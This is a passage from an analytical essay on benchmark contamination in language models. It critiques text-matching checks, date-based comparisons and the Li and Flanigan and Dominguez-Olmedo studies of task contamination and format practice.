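Yang and colleagues also discuss two GSM8K problems, one from the test set and one from the training set. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24, he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The task is to find the sum of the father's and brother's current ages. In the training problem, Diane is 16, and the same relationships will hold between her and two other people when she turns 30. Yang and colleagues say that only the numbers differ, but the names and sentence order differ too.

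The longest run of words the two questions share is eight words long, "what is the sum of the ages of". The pair would pass the 13-word rule, while an eight-word search would flag it because of this stock phrase. The answers are 50 and 47, so memorising one doesn't give the other, but the same method solves both questions.

Yang and colleagues suspect that models trained on such cases memorise the solutions and generalise poorly beyond the patterns they have seen. They did not test this, and they leave the field to decide whether such cases count as contamination. The Diane problem counts under Li and Flanigan's definition, because any solved example of the task does.

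### Why matching misses practice on a task

All the checks described so far compare one test question with one training document at a time. Let s(t, d) be the similarity between a test question t and a training document d, and let τ be the threshold. The result of the check is

C = the number of test questions t for which at least one document d has s(t, d) ≥ τ.

Suppose the developer now adds solved examples of the benchmark's task to the corpus, none of them similar enough to any test question to reach τ. C stays the same whether the developer adds ten examples or ten million, even though task contamination depends on the number of solved examples. A better similarity measure changes which pairs reach the threshold, but C still does not measure how much practice the rest of the corpus provides.

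A smaller n does not solve the problem, because short matches often come from a shared format. Yang and colleagues give the example of two abstract algebra questions from MMLU, each with two statements to judge. One is about groups of order p² and Sylow subgroups, and the other is about groups of order 42. Both offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". With their letters, the options make 12 identical words in a row, so a ten-word search flags the pair. They rightly call this a false positive, because neither question reveals the answer to the other.

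Yet the shared options could be a sign of practice with the benchmark's format, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would count as training on the test task. A search for leaked questions has to ignore these matches to be useful. A developer who counted them would find questions in the same format on every subject and miss algebra problems in any other format. So the search can't measure practice on algebra, whatever the value of n.

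Comparing scores on clean and dirty questions also fails to detect task contamination. Suppose a model would get a fraction p of the questions right without any practice. Practice on the task adds b to its accuracy on every question, and having seen a particular question adds a further r. If the two sets are equally difficult, the model scores p + b on the clean questions and p + b + r on the dirty ones. The difference is r, which does not depend on b. A small difference is therefore evidence that leaked questions did little to raise the score, but the model could still have had any amount of practice on the task.

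For example, the overlap check for GPT-3 marked only 21 of the 277 questions in the entailment dataset RTE as dirty. The model answered 71.4% of the dirty questions and 71.5% of the clean ones correctly, so Brown and colleagues had no reason to suspect a problem. Li and Flanigan later extracted RTE examples from an early model in the GPT-3 series, though it may not have had the same training data as the 2020 model. Even if the training data was the same, the clean and dirty scores could still have matched.

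Task examples can still be found when the training data are open. A program could search the corpus for documents that contain solved entailment problems, without comparing them with any test question. Judge models make this feasible on a larger scale than Li and Flanigan's search by hand. But it is much less clear what a developer should do with the results. A developer can delete a leaked question with almost no loss to the model, but deleting every solved entailment problem would remove the material it needs to learn the task.

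### What developers check now

Recent reports describe better searches for reworded questions, but most of their rules explicitly exempt examples that merely share a task. Some developers still rely on text matching alone. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes searching for runs of eight tokens. Rare runs count more than common ones, short questions need a closer match than long ones, and the team removes any document that scores 0.85 or more. This weighting is like a softer version of GPT-3's exception for common runs, since a template that appears in thousands of documents adds little to the score.

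The report acknowledges that the search will not find paraphrased or translated questions. For GSM8K and ARC (a benchmark of school science questions), the search counts only matches with the test split, so a copy of the Diane problem could stay in the corpus. The search removed no more than 0.026% of the documents in any dataset. The team also used predicted scores on 13 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, to choose its data mixture. This is a form of training on the test task, and no text search can detect it.

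Text matching is especially weak for agent tasks, because two tasks can require the same work on different files. *Tmax* (2026), which presents a training recipe for command-line agents, compares its task descriptions with those of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and TB-Lite and finds no shared run of 13 tokens with either. The paper describes a longer required match as "stricter", meaning that it produces fewer spurious matches. A longer required match also misses more rewordings, so 0% overlap here rules out little beyond copied descriptions.

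Zou and colleagues, whose command-line environments follow the five-part format of Terminal-Bench, checked much more thoroughly. They compared all their training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks and found no shared run of 13 tokens. They then used several measures of word and phrase similarity to pick 190 of the closest pairs, and had a GPT-5.6 model read both descriptions in full. They told it to flag copies, light paraphrases, and tasks that kept the same distinctive structure under new names, but not pairs that shared only tools, domain knowledge or common work patterns. It flagged none, and the team kept every task.

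This is good evidence that the training set did not contain disguised Terminal-Bench tasks. It does not show how much the agent gained from 1,535 tasks in the same format, because the judge's instructions excluded that kind of similarity. The shortlist also came entirely from measures of shared wording, so a task that required the same solution but described it in different words might never have reached the judge.

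NVIDIA used a broader definition of contamination. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports checking all the data for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, using shared runs of text, embeddings and a judge, Claude Opus 4.6. The judge gives each pair of a training example and a benchmark problem one of six labels. Four count as contamination: a direct copy, a paraphrase, a training problem whose solution yields the benchmark's answer, and a problem that uses the same method with different surface details or numbers. A pair that shares only its topic, domain or format is labeled "style_overlap", which does not count. NVIDIA removes a training example if a contaminating label comes with a severity of at least 3 out of 4.

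The potter problem would fit NVIDIA's definition of a shared method, so this rule covers some of what Li and Flanigan call task contamination. But the judge checks only the nearest candidates for each question, mainly the top 20 by combined similarity. If a dataset contained thousands of problems with the same method, most could remain in it unchecked.

NVIDIA also measured how well each part of the check worked, using questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. It altered the questions in 13 ways, from changing letter case to translation and abstraction, and mixed in unaltered questions from other benchmarks. Matching shared runs alone found about a quarter of the altered questions, and embeddings alone found about half. The judge found most of them, with one false alarm among 12,763 unrelated questions. It mainly missed questions with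 many words removed and heavily abstracted questions, which often no longer identified the original. A sufficiently abstract version of a test question is just another example of the task, so the judge became less reliable where test-item contamination gradually becomes task contamination.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) define contamination in a way that excludes such examples. Their report, *IronLLM*, describes a small model from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng for use in robots and cars. They searched the pretraining data for five-word runs, again giving more weight to rare ones, and scored the overlap in both questions and answers. For the instruction-tuning data, they added an embedding search, a judge model and a final human inspection. They counted an example as contaminated only if it matched a benchmark item in both meaning and what it tested. They did not count examples that were "semantically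 related but independently constructed."

This is a sensible rule for finding leaked questions, and it agrees with the narrower definitions in the literature, such as that of Palavalli and colleagues. But it would not count an independently written potter problem as contamination, nor a million others like it. When the IronLLM team removed the contaminated questions from GSM8K, the model's score fell only from 78.6 to 76.9, and on most benchmarks the change was within 2.5 points. They concluded that contamination had little effect on their results, but this holds only for contamination as they defined it.

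Elsewhere in the report, the team did address practice on tasks, as a question about the data mixture. They found that more instruction-style data in pretraining could raise the base model's scores, and they limited that data partly to avoid crediting pretraining with gains that belonged to later stages.

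## Twelve models tested on older and newer datasets

Outsiders could not search the training data of most leading models in 2023, so Li and Flanigan looked mainly at what the models could do. They published their study that December and describe it as the first systematic analysis of task contamination. All twelve of its models are long superseded, but the study is still worth examining closely because its method of comparing older and newer datasets remains in wide use and its data are detailed enough to test its conclusions.

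### The design

Five of the models belong to OpenAI's GPT-3 series, from the original davinci of 2020 to GPT-3.5-turbo of March 2023. The other seven are open models: Fairseq MoE, GPT-J, OPT, BLOOM, LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. Alpaca and Vicuna are further-trained versions of LLaMA.

Each model was tested on 16 classification datasets, in which the answer is one of a few fixed labels, and on Spider, in which the model turns an English question into a SQL database query. Nine of the classification datasets came out between 2009 and 2019, and seven between 2021 and 2023. The 12 models and 16 classification datasets make 192 pairings. In 136 of them, the dataset was public before the developer collected the model's training data, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards. A model cannot have trained on a dataset that did not exist yet, so better results on the earlier datasets might come from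 exposure during training.

Raw accuracy is a poor way to compare such different datasets, so Li and Flanigan checked whether each model beat the majority baseline, which is the score a program gets by always giving the most common label. A model that cannot beat this baseline has shown no useful skill at the task. The baseline ranges from 39.7% on one set of news sentences with three sentiment labels to 72.8% on CREPE, a dataset about questions with false assumptions.

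This chronological comparison was one of four methods. The others look for direct evidence:

- Training data inspection: searching the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna for typical phrases, then reading the hits.
- Task example extraction: asking a model to write training examples for a named task. The examples need not match any real dataset.
- Exact-match generation: checking whether a model's SQL query is identical to Spider's reference query when the prompt leaves out the names of the tables and columns.

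Li and Flanigan say that these three methods have high precision and low recall, so a hit is strong evidence of contamination but the absence of one proves little. They regard the chronological comparison as having high recall and low precision. It should detect most task contamination, but anything else that makes newer datasets harder for a model will produce the same result.

Results for Alpaca and Vicuna confirm the low recall. Alpaca's fine-tuning data contained examples of film-review sentiment and of metaphors in headlines, yet Alpaca produced neither when asked. Vicuna produced examples of news sentiment, but the inspection had no search phrase for that task. The search pattern for the paraphrase dataset MRPC may never have worked, because the version printed in the appendix begins with a doubled "p" and would not match the word "paraphrase".

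The claim that extraction has high precision is doubtful. The prompt for film reviews asks for several examples of sentiment analysis with "positive" and "negative" as labels. Any model that follows instructions well can invent a short review and label it, whether or not it has seen a labelled review. The number of tasks with successful extraction rose from three for davinci-001 to seven for davinci-002 and 13 for davinci-003. Either growing exposure or growing competence would produce this pattern. Competence doesn't fully explain the results, since even GPT-3.5-turbo failed on three tasks whose prompts described the format in detail.

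### The gap and the difficulty of the datasets

The scores in the appendix give these counts of pairings in which the model beat the majority baseline:

| Prompt | Dataset public before data collection | Dataset released afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67 of 136 (49%) | 7 of 56 (13%) |
| Few-shot | 91 of 136 (67%) | 12 of 56 (21%) |

Li and Flanigan report that both gaps are statistically significant at the 99% level. That probably overstates the certainty, because the 192 pairs of model and dataset are not independent. Each of the 16 datasets appears twelve times, and several of the models are versions of one another.

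The gaps are nonetheless large, and the obvious alternative explanation is that newer datasets are harder. To account for this, Li and Flanigan left out two tasks known to be difficult for language models, including GSM8K. For the rest, they checked the accuracy of language models fine-tuned on each dataset and found no relation to the year of release (R² = 0.001).

This shows only that the newer datasets are no harder for a model trained on them. They could still be harder for a model that wasn't, because labels such as "hawkish" or "metaphorical" may be easy to learn from a few thousand examples but hard to apply from a one-line instruction. The newer datasets also have more labels. Four of the seven use three, compared with one of the nine older datasets.

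A better control is to hold the datasets fixed and compare models. StrategyQA, the two NewsMTSC sets of news sentiment, and NLI4Wills allow this because they became public before data collection for some models and after it for others. The other twelve datasets cannot separate the effect of the date from the effect of the dataset, because the nine oldest were public before any model's data collection and the three from 2023 came after all of it. On the four usable datasets, models beat the baseline zero-shot in 7 of the 28 model-dataset pairings where exposure was possible and in 2 of the 20 where it was not. With few-shot prompts, the counts were 17 of 28 and 2 of 20.

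A gap remains, and it is still wide in the few-shot setting. But models with later training data also tended to be better overall, which could produce the same difference. The open models' results also weaken the case for contamination. In 19 of the 28 pairings, an open model could have seen the dataset, but it never beat the baseline zero-shot.

In many of the zero-shot failures, the model probably didn't give a recognisable answer. LLaMA scored 2.2% on one of the news sentiment sets, where random guessing among three labels would score about 33%. The original davinci scored 0.3% on SST-2, the film review dataset, and 91.7% once the prompt contained examples. It could tell good reviews from bad ones but had not learned to reply with one of the two expected words unless it was shown examples. Training on similar prompts would teach it to do this, and so would general training in following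 instructions.

### Instruction tuning as a rival explanation

The GPT-3 series improved greatly on the older datasets from one version to the next, while the open models stayed near the baseline. OpenAI was tuning its models to follow instructions over the same period, which could explain the improvement. Li and Flanigan reject this explanation, arguing that better instruction following should help on all datasets. Between davinci-001 and davinci-002, performance rose on the datasets from before 2021 but fell on the later ones.

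Their appendix supports this only for zero-shot prompts. On the seven later datasets, the average zero-shot score fell from 46.0 to 40.8, but the average few-shot score rose from 47.9 to 53.4. Zero-shot scores fell on five of the seven datasets and rose on two. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of the seven would fall about 23% of the time.

The zero-shot changes also match the datasets' release dates poorly. By Li and Flanigan's dating, StrategyQA and the two NewsMTSC sets came out early enough to be in davinci-002's training data, but its scores on all three fell. Its scores rose on FOMC and NewsMet, which were not released until 2023. Instruction tuning therefore remains a plausible cause of much of the improvement. It also overlaps with contamination, because tuning a model on solved examples of standard tasks both teaches it to follow instructions and trains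 it on those tasks.

### The 51 pairings without signs of contamination

In 51 pairings, the dataset came out after the model's training data was collected and the model produced no examples of the task. The model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of these pairings, counting both kinds of prompt. In that case, davinci-001 scored 50.4% zero-shot on a news sentiment dataset, against a baseline of 39.7%. If the 51 pairings are a fair sample, these models had hardly any ability to do a classification task they had not been trained on.

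The 51 pairings are not a fair sample, because 31 of them come from models that Li and Flanigan mark as having no instruction tuning. These models could not follow a request to write examples, so the failed extraction is not evidence either way, and only the release date suggests that they had not seen the task. They were also the models most likely to fail at any zero-shot prompt.

That leaves 20 pairings, and only seven involve the three strongest models, davinci-002, davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo. Three of the seven use NLI4Wills, which requires the model to apply a statute to a clause of a will. Three more use CREPE, which has the highest baseline. The last is davinci-002 on NewsMet. The evidence about capable models on unseen tasks therefore comes almost entirely from two unusually demanding datasets.

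The filter also removed all three pairings of these models with FOMC, because each model could write examples of that task. Their zero-shot scores on it were 61.5%, 54.0% and 59.5%, against a baseline of 49.4%. If a model's ability to write examples reflects competence as well as exposure, excluding those pairings removes the cases where a capable model was most likely to succeed. The count of 1 in 51 is accurate, but it is weak evidence that models cannot do new tasks.

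Calling the 51 pairings clean is also a problem. The abstract describes them as tasks with "no possibility of task contamination", while the body of the extended version more cautiously describes tasks without "demonstrated possibility" of it. The cautious wording is right because a release date only limits when a model could have seen a particular dataset. People were writing about entailment, sentiment and metaphor long before 2021, and a model could have learned from that writing.

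### What further training did to LLaMA

Alpaca and Vicuna allow a more direct test because both were fine-tuned from LLaMA on data that was available. Li and Flanigan counted the task examples in that data and compared each model's accuracy with LLaMA's, averaging the zero-shot and few-shot changes. The table shows the two changes separately for some of the most informative cases.

| Model and task | Examples found | Zero-shot, LLaMA to tuned model | Few-shot, LLaMA to tuned model | Average change | Majority baseline |
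|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, SST-2 (film reviews) | 8 | 57.8 to 87.3 | 93.6 to 93.2 | +14.6 | 50.9 |
| Alpaca, NewsMet (metaphors) | 4 | 31.0 to 46.9 | 52.3 to 50.9 | +7.2 | 52.3 |
| Vicuna, RTE (entailment) | 33 | 63.2 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 71.8 | +10.6 | 52.7 |
| Vicuna, WNLI (entailment) | 33 | 46.5 to 43.7 | 46.5 to 64.8 | +7.7 | 56.3 |
| Vicuna, QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 28 | 51.5 to 59.0 | 57.7 to 70.3 | +10.0 | 50.5 |
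| Vicuna, FOMC (monetary policy) | 1 | 39.1 to 28.4 | 50.2 to 50.0 | −5.4 | 49.4 |
| Alpaca, CREPE (false assumptions) | 0 | 20.4 to 67.2 | 71.2 to 72.8 | +24.2 | 72.8 |
| Vicuna, CB (entailment) | 0 | 41.1 to 12.5 | 71.4 to 53.6 | −23.2 | 50.0 |

Accuracy rose in all five cases where the search found more than one example. Across both models, the search found no examples in 18 cases, and accuracy rose in only four of those. This is some of the best evidence in the study because the models share a starting point and differ mainly in their later training. It suggests that a few dozen examples, or even fewer, might be enough to raise accuracy.

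But the largest gain, Alpaca's 24.2 points on CREPE, came almost entirely in the zero-shot setting, and Alpaca never passed the baseline. Its few-shot score equals the baseline to the decimal, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer to every question. Alpaca had probably learned to reply "yes" or "no" when asked to, rather than to recognise a false assumption. Learning to answer in the requested form could also explain its gain on film reviews. LLaMA already scored 93.6% on those with examples in the prompt, so there was little left for Alpaca to learn about sentiment.

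Vicuna's results are harder to explain this way, because its gains on RTE and WNLI appeared only in the few-shot scores. Those two gains count as one piece of evidence, though, because the inspection searched for the same word, "entailment", for both datasets and reported 33 examples for each. It also used that word for CB, a third entailment dataset with an extra "neutral" label, but reported no examples for Vicuna. Vicuna did much worse than LLaMA on CB. If practice on entailment had helped in general, its CB score should have improved too. The benefit may have been specific to questions with two labels.

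### Database queries

On Spider, Li and Flanigan counted how many of each model's queries matched the reference word for word when the prompt left out the database's structure. They then measured accuracy with the structure included. Models with more exact matches were also more accurate. The paper's text gives the correlation as R = 0.88, but a figure caption gives R² = 0.88. Exact matches would account for about 77% of the variation in accuracy if the text is correct, and 88% if the caption is.

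The correlation is strong on either reading, but it cannot establish the cause. Li and Flanigan argue that a model which reproduces the exact name of a table without being shown it must have seen the data. Their own sample prompt is a counterexample. The question is how many singers there are, and the reference query is `SELECT count(*) FROM singer`, which anyone who knows SQL might write. A model that is better at SQL will guess more of these conventional queries and will also be more accurate when given the structure, so both would rise together without any contamination. Li and Flanigan acknowledge that they cannot tell how much contamination contributed to accuracy.

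Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL*, ran a better-controlled test on GPT-3.5. They built a new dataset, Termite, with ten handmade databases and 202 questions, and encrypted it to keep web crawlers from reading it. Termite resembles Spider in database size, column-name style and query complexity. Ten people who knew SQL picked the right query from three options about equally often on both datasets, 91% of the time for Spider and 94% for Termite.

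GPT-3.5 generally did better on Spider than on Termite. It correctly answered 90% of the easy questions in Spider and 74% of those in Termite. On hard questions, it scored 49% and 28%, though on the very hardest it scored about 31% on both datasets. When the researchers hid a quarter of the column names, GPT-3.5 restored 33% of them on Spider and 13% on Termite. Removing the information that links one table to another lowered its score on easy questions by 12 points on Termite but did not lower it on Spider.

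This is good evidence that Spider's databases were in GPT-3.5's training data, but not of task contamination, because training on writing SQL would have helped on Termite too.

### Later comparisons by date

Most later studies that use dates compare older and newer questions of the same kind. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues made this comparison two months before Li and Flanigan's paper, in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), using programming and mathematical problems from the websites Codeforces and Project Euler. They found that GPT models' success depended on a problem's release date and its popularity on GitHub, and took this as strong evidence of contamination.

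Using one kind of question avoids comparing tasks as different as film reviews and wills. But practice on programming problems raises scores on questions from both before and after the training cutoff, so comparing the two sets can't detect it, just as comparing clean and dirty questions can't. A drop in scores at the cutoff suggests that questions or solutions leaked, but the absence of a drop isn't evidence for or against task contamination.

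The results since then have been mixed:

- *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found that GPT-4o's success rate on Java tasks dropped after its cutoff, from 52.0% to 32.8%. On Scala tasks, the rate went from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, it stayed low and stable. Harder tasks alone would probably have lowered all four, unless the scores in the rarer languages had little room to fall.
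- *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that code models do not necessarily do worse on data from after their cutoff and sometimes do better.
- *ReasoningWeekly* (2025), a benchmark of weekly word puzzles, found no significant difference between puzzles from before and after December 2024 (p = 0.129), although its creators think it likely that models had trained on the older ones.

The disagreement may come partly from how researchers write the questions. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 problems, covering 26 months. Eight models from four companies scored an average of 2.2 points higher on problems from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same papers, and scores on these mostly fell after the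 cutoff. When a model judged the answers, the drops ranged from under one point to about five.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems on which earlier work had found a clear drop at the cutoff for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The drop was no longer clear after a language model reworded the problems without changing the solutions. They conclude that such a drop depends heavily on the wording of the questions, and they warn against treating its absence as proof that a model is uncontaminated. In this form, chronological comparison shares a weakness with text matching, even though it was supposed to catch what text matching misses, because it responds mainly to questions that stay close to their source.

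Recent models can score highly on newly written questions. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on science olympiads. Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, scored 28 out of 30 on the theory problems of the July 2026 International Physics Olympiad and full marks on the May 2026 American physics olympiad. A Gemini model graded the answers, but its totals on the 2025 international physics and chemistry exams were within one point of those that olympiad medallists gave.

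*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, which draws new questions from recent mathematics papers, usually every month, and gives models no internet access. The best model's score rose within a year from just under 20% (GPT-5) to 80.6% (GPT-6.1 Sol). Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's results on question sets from before and after its release are almost always very consistent, and they see this as a sign that their precautions against contamination work.

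Such results rule out leaked answers as the main explanation for these scores. They do not overturn Li and Flanigan's finding about unpractised tasks, because the new questions were physics olympiad problems and mathematical problems with a definite answer, which are among the most heavily practised tasks. Properly repeating the 2023 experiment would require tasks that first appeared after a model's training, and none of these later studies provides them. It would also require a way to establish that a task is new, because a dataset's release date does not show this.

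## The same questions asked with and without answer options

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (ICLR 2025) measured the effect of training on a test's task without relying on dataset release dates. They gave many models the same extra training on the task and looked at which ones improved. They also asked the same questions with and without lettered answer options. They conclude that newer models outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of compute mainly because the newer models had more training on the test's task. The evidence is strong for multiple-choice questions and weaker for mathematics.

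### Models of equal training cost

The study covers 56 base models with public weights: 34 from before November 2023, two from that month and 20 from 2024. The smallest has 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and the largest has 70 billion. Larger models with more training data usually score higher anyway, so a fair comparison has to take this into account. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt estimated each model's pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its pretraining, with a standard approximation:

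C ≈ 6 · N · D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Pythia 6.9B has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (0.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²² operations. Llama 2 7B is about the same size but trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its total is 8.4 × 10²² operations, almost seven times as many.

They then fitted this formula to the scores on each benchmark:

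A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU with its four options and practically zero on GSM8K, where the answer is a number.
- c_e is the point on the log-compute scale where scores start to rise above guessing. Below it, the "max" keeps the whole compute term at zero.
- α is how fast accuracy rises with log compute beyond that point.
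- N has a new meaning here: it is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- ε is whatever the rest of the formula leaves unexplained.

The estimate of θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. If an older model scores 45% on MMLU, the formula predicts 52.3% for a newer one trained with the same amount of compute. The formula fits well (R² is 0.943 for MMLU and 0.901 for GSM8K), though it assumes that newer models have the same lead at every scale. The researchers treated each model family as one group when testing for significance, since models from one developer tend to share training data.

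The exact cutoff date matters little. Newer models led older ones by 7.4 points on MMLU and 15.8 on GSM8K with a September 2023 cutoff, and by 5.6 and 14.6 points with a January 2024 cutoff. But the date is only a rough proxy for how developers chose their training data. When the researchers compared models trained on both English and Chinese with models trained mainly on English, the bilingual group led by 9.2 points on MMLU, a larger lead than the newer models had with either cutoff.

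Almost all of the 56 models came out after MMLU and GSM8K, so the older ones could also have trained on leaked questions. Leaks would explain the newer models' lead only if those models had seen many more leaked questions. This is possible, since copies of a popular benchmark spread across the web over time.

### Equal practice for every model

To test whether training on the task explained the lead, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same task examples and then tested it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 solved problems from Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. MetaMathQA is a collection of reworded GSM8K and MATH training problems that was also used to train Stable LM 2. They trained each model for three passes over the data.

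This tuning is very small compared with pretraining. Three passes over the multiple-choice questions come to 90 million tokens, about one for every 22,000 tokens in Llama 2's pretraining. Tuning all 56 models still took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, while all the testing took about 400 hours.

After tuning, the gap between newer and older models was half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. On MMLU, the newer models were now slightly behind. The older models had gained far more from the tuning, and some that had scored at chance made double-digit improvements. The newer ones gained little, as one would expect if they had already been trained on the task.

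The researchers then tried to reproduce the gap using only older models. They left one copy of each model unchanged and tuned another for a single pass. The tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These gaps were slightly larger than those between the newer and older models, as the researchers had expected, because every tuned copy had been trained on the task, whereas some newer models may not have been. After they tuned both groups further, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

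A modest amount of practice can produce a lead of the observed size, and giving every model more practice removes it. This does not prove that the newer models got their lead through practice. The format experiment provides separate evidence and requires no tuning.

### Letters and likely answers

One example question is "Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?", with the options oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. In the cloze format, a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four answers as the next words after the question. In the multiple-choice format, it compares the probabilities of the letters A to D.

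*OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, describes the multiple-choice format as unnatural for a model that has only learned to predict the next token. The model may have learned that plants take in carbon dioxide but not that it should reply with that option's letter, "B". Small models are often strongly biased toward "A", whatever the question.

The cloze format tends to favor short answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the model gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.35, and gives the two tokens of "carbon dioxide" 0.3 and 0.9. The product is 0.27, so oxygen is chosen. If the program corrects for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here the square root of 0.27, carbon dioxide scores 0.52 and is chosen instead. *OLMES* notes that there are several ways to make this correction, and that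 the cloze format cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above".

By convention, the Hugging Face leaderboard used the cloze format for ARC and HellaSwag and the multiple-choice format for MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested all three benchmarks both ways. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between newer and older models of equal compute.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after tuning every model |
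|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. The MMLU figure in that column comes from the direct comparison of formats and differs slightly from the 7.3 in the main analysis. The newer models had no advantage on the leaderboard's own version of ARC, but they led by 12 points when the same questions came with lettered options.

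Memorising the test questions cannot easily explain this. If the newer models had memorised the ARC questions with their answers, they should have assigned the right answers a high probability in the cloze format, which is closest to reciting a text, and so led in that format too.

The last column of the table makes it unlikely that the newer models led because they had memorised the letters of the correct answers. If the leaked copies listed lettered options and gave the answer only as a letter, a model might have memorised "B" without learning to continue the question with "carbon dioxide". It would then do well only in the multiple-choice format. But the tuning questions came from the training sets of other benchmarks, so they could not have taught the older models the answers to HellaSwag's test questions. If memorised answers had given the newer models their lead, most of it should have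 remained after the tuning, but it fell from 11.4 points to 0.9.

This evidence concerns the difference between newer and older models, so leaks may still have raised both groups' scores by similar amounts. It does not apply to GSM8K, whose questions have no options to remove.

### Is the cloze score a better measure of knowledge?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer from the MMLU result that newer models score higher mainly because they are better at multiple choice, and "not because they necessarily 'know more'". This inference holds only if the cloze format would reveal any difference in knowledge.

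On MMLU, a cloze test might hide part of a difference between models' scores. Many exam questions refer to their options ("Which of the following is true?") and make little sense without them. When Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) converted benchmarks to open answers in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, they removed such questions, along with questions that were not complete sentences. This left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. If a cloze test includes many questions that nobody could answer without the options, all the scores will move closer together. The best cloze scores on MMLU were only around 50%, compared with around 70% in the multiple-choice format.

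But a narrower range would perhaps halve a gap of 6.8 points, not shrink it to 0.8. The objection also applies much less to HellaSwag, because picking the most plausible continuation of a text suits the cloze format well. The inference therefore seems right for these models, though the MMLU result alone would support it less strongly.

A later study, *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), tracked when a single model became able to answer questions about the same facts in different formats during training. The model could complete sentences after 70,000 training steps, answer open questions after 85,000, and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. It could not pick the false option until 868,000 steps. A multiple-choice test after 80,000 steps would have suggested that the model knew almost none of these facts, although it could already complete sentences about them.

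The Allen Institute for AI tests each base model with and without answer options and reports the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes this rule, which comes from *OLMES*. The rule avoids penalizing a model that has never learned to answer with a letter, but the comparison is still unequal. A model with practice at multiple choice can compare the options before it answers, while an unpractised one gets a cloze score, from a format that doesn't show the options.

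### Benchmarks chosen to avoid leaks

Hugging Face revised its leaderboard in June 2024, partly because of contamination. It chose new benchmarks it considered free of leaks, including GPQA, whose creators restrict access to the questions, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark that was too new to have spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested their models on five of the new benchmarks. They reused their already tuned models, so none of the tuning was specific to these benchmarks. The table again gives gaps in percentage points.

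| Benchmark | Before tuning | After tuning every model |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, cut to four options | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The newer models led significantly on all the benchmarks before tuning. On GPQA and MuSR, where leaks were least likely, the lead disappeared after tuning on other multiple-choice questions, which is further evidence that it came from practice with the format. A new or secret benchmark can therefore be free of test-item contamination and still favour models that have practised its task. However, the gaps are small because these base models scored close to chance on GPQA.

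On MMLU-Pro and MATH, a significant gap remained. The tuning questions mostly had four options, so the models had practised choosing among A to D but not MMLU-Pro's additional options, E to J. When the researchers randomly removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the remaining gap shrank to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. For MATH, they suggest that the tuning problems contained too little mathematical typesetting. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the newer models may instead have been somewhat better at hard mathematics.

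### Rankings, progress and the price of a point

Differences in how much models practiced a task during training can change which one looks best. The study compares three model families: EleutherAI's Pythia, trained on a curated collection that probably contains few task examples; Llama 2, trained mostly on web text; and Qwen 1.5, trained on a mixture that included instruction data. Before tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than the others at equal compute, while the Pythia models did no better than chance at any size. After tuning, all three families improved with compute at nearly the same rate, and none stood out.

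Across all 56 models, tuning changed a model's rank by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one model moved 21 places on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to compare base models by their raw scores, since developers nearly always tune a base model before anyone uses it. A buyer who picked Qwen over Pythia for its MMLU score might have found that the difference disappeared after tuning both for the same job.

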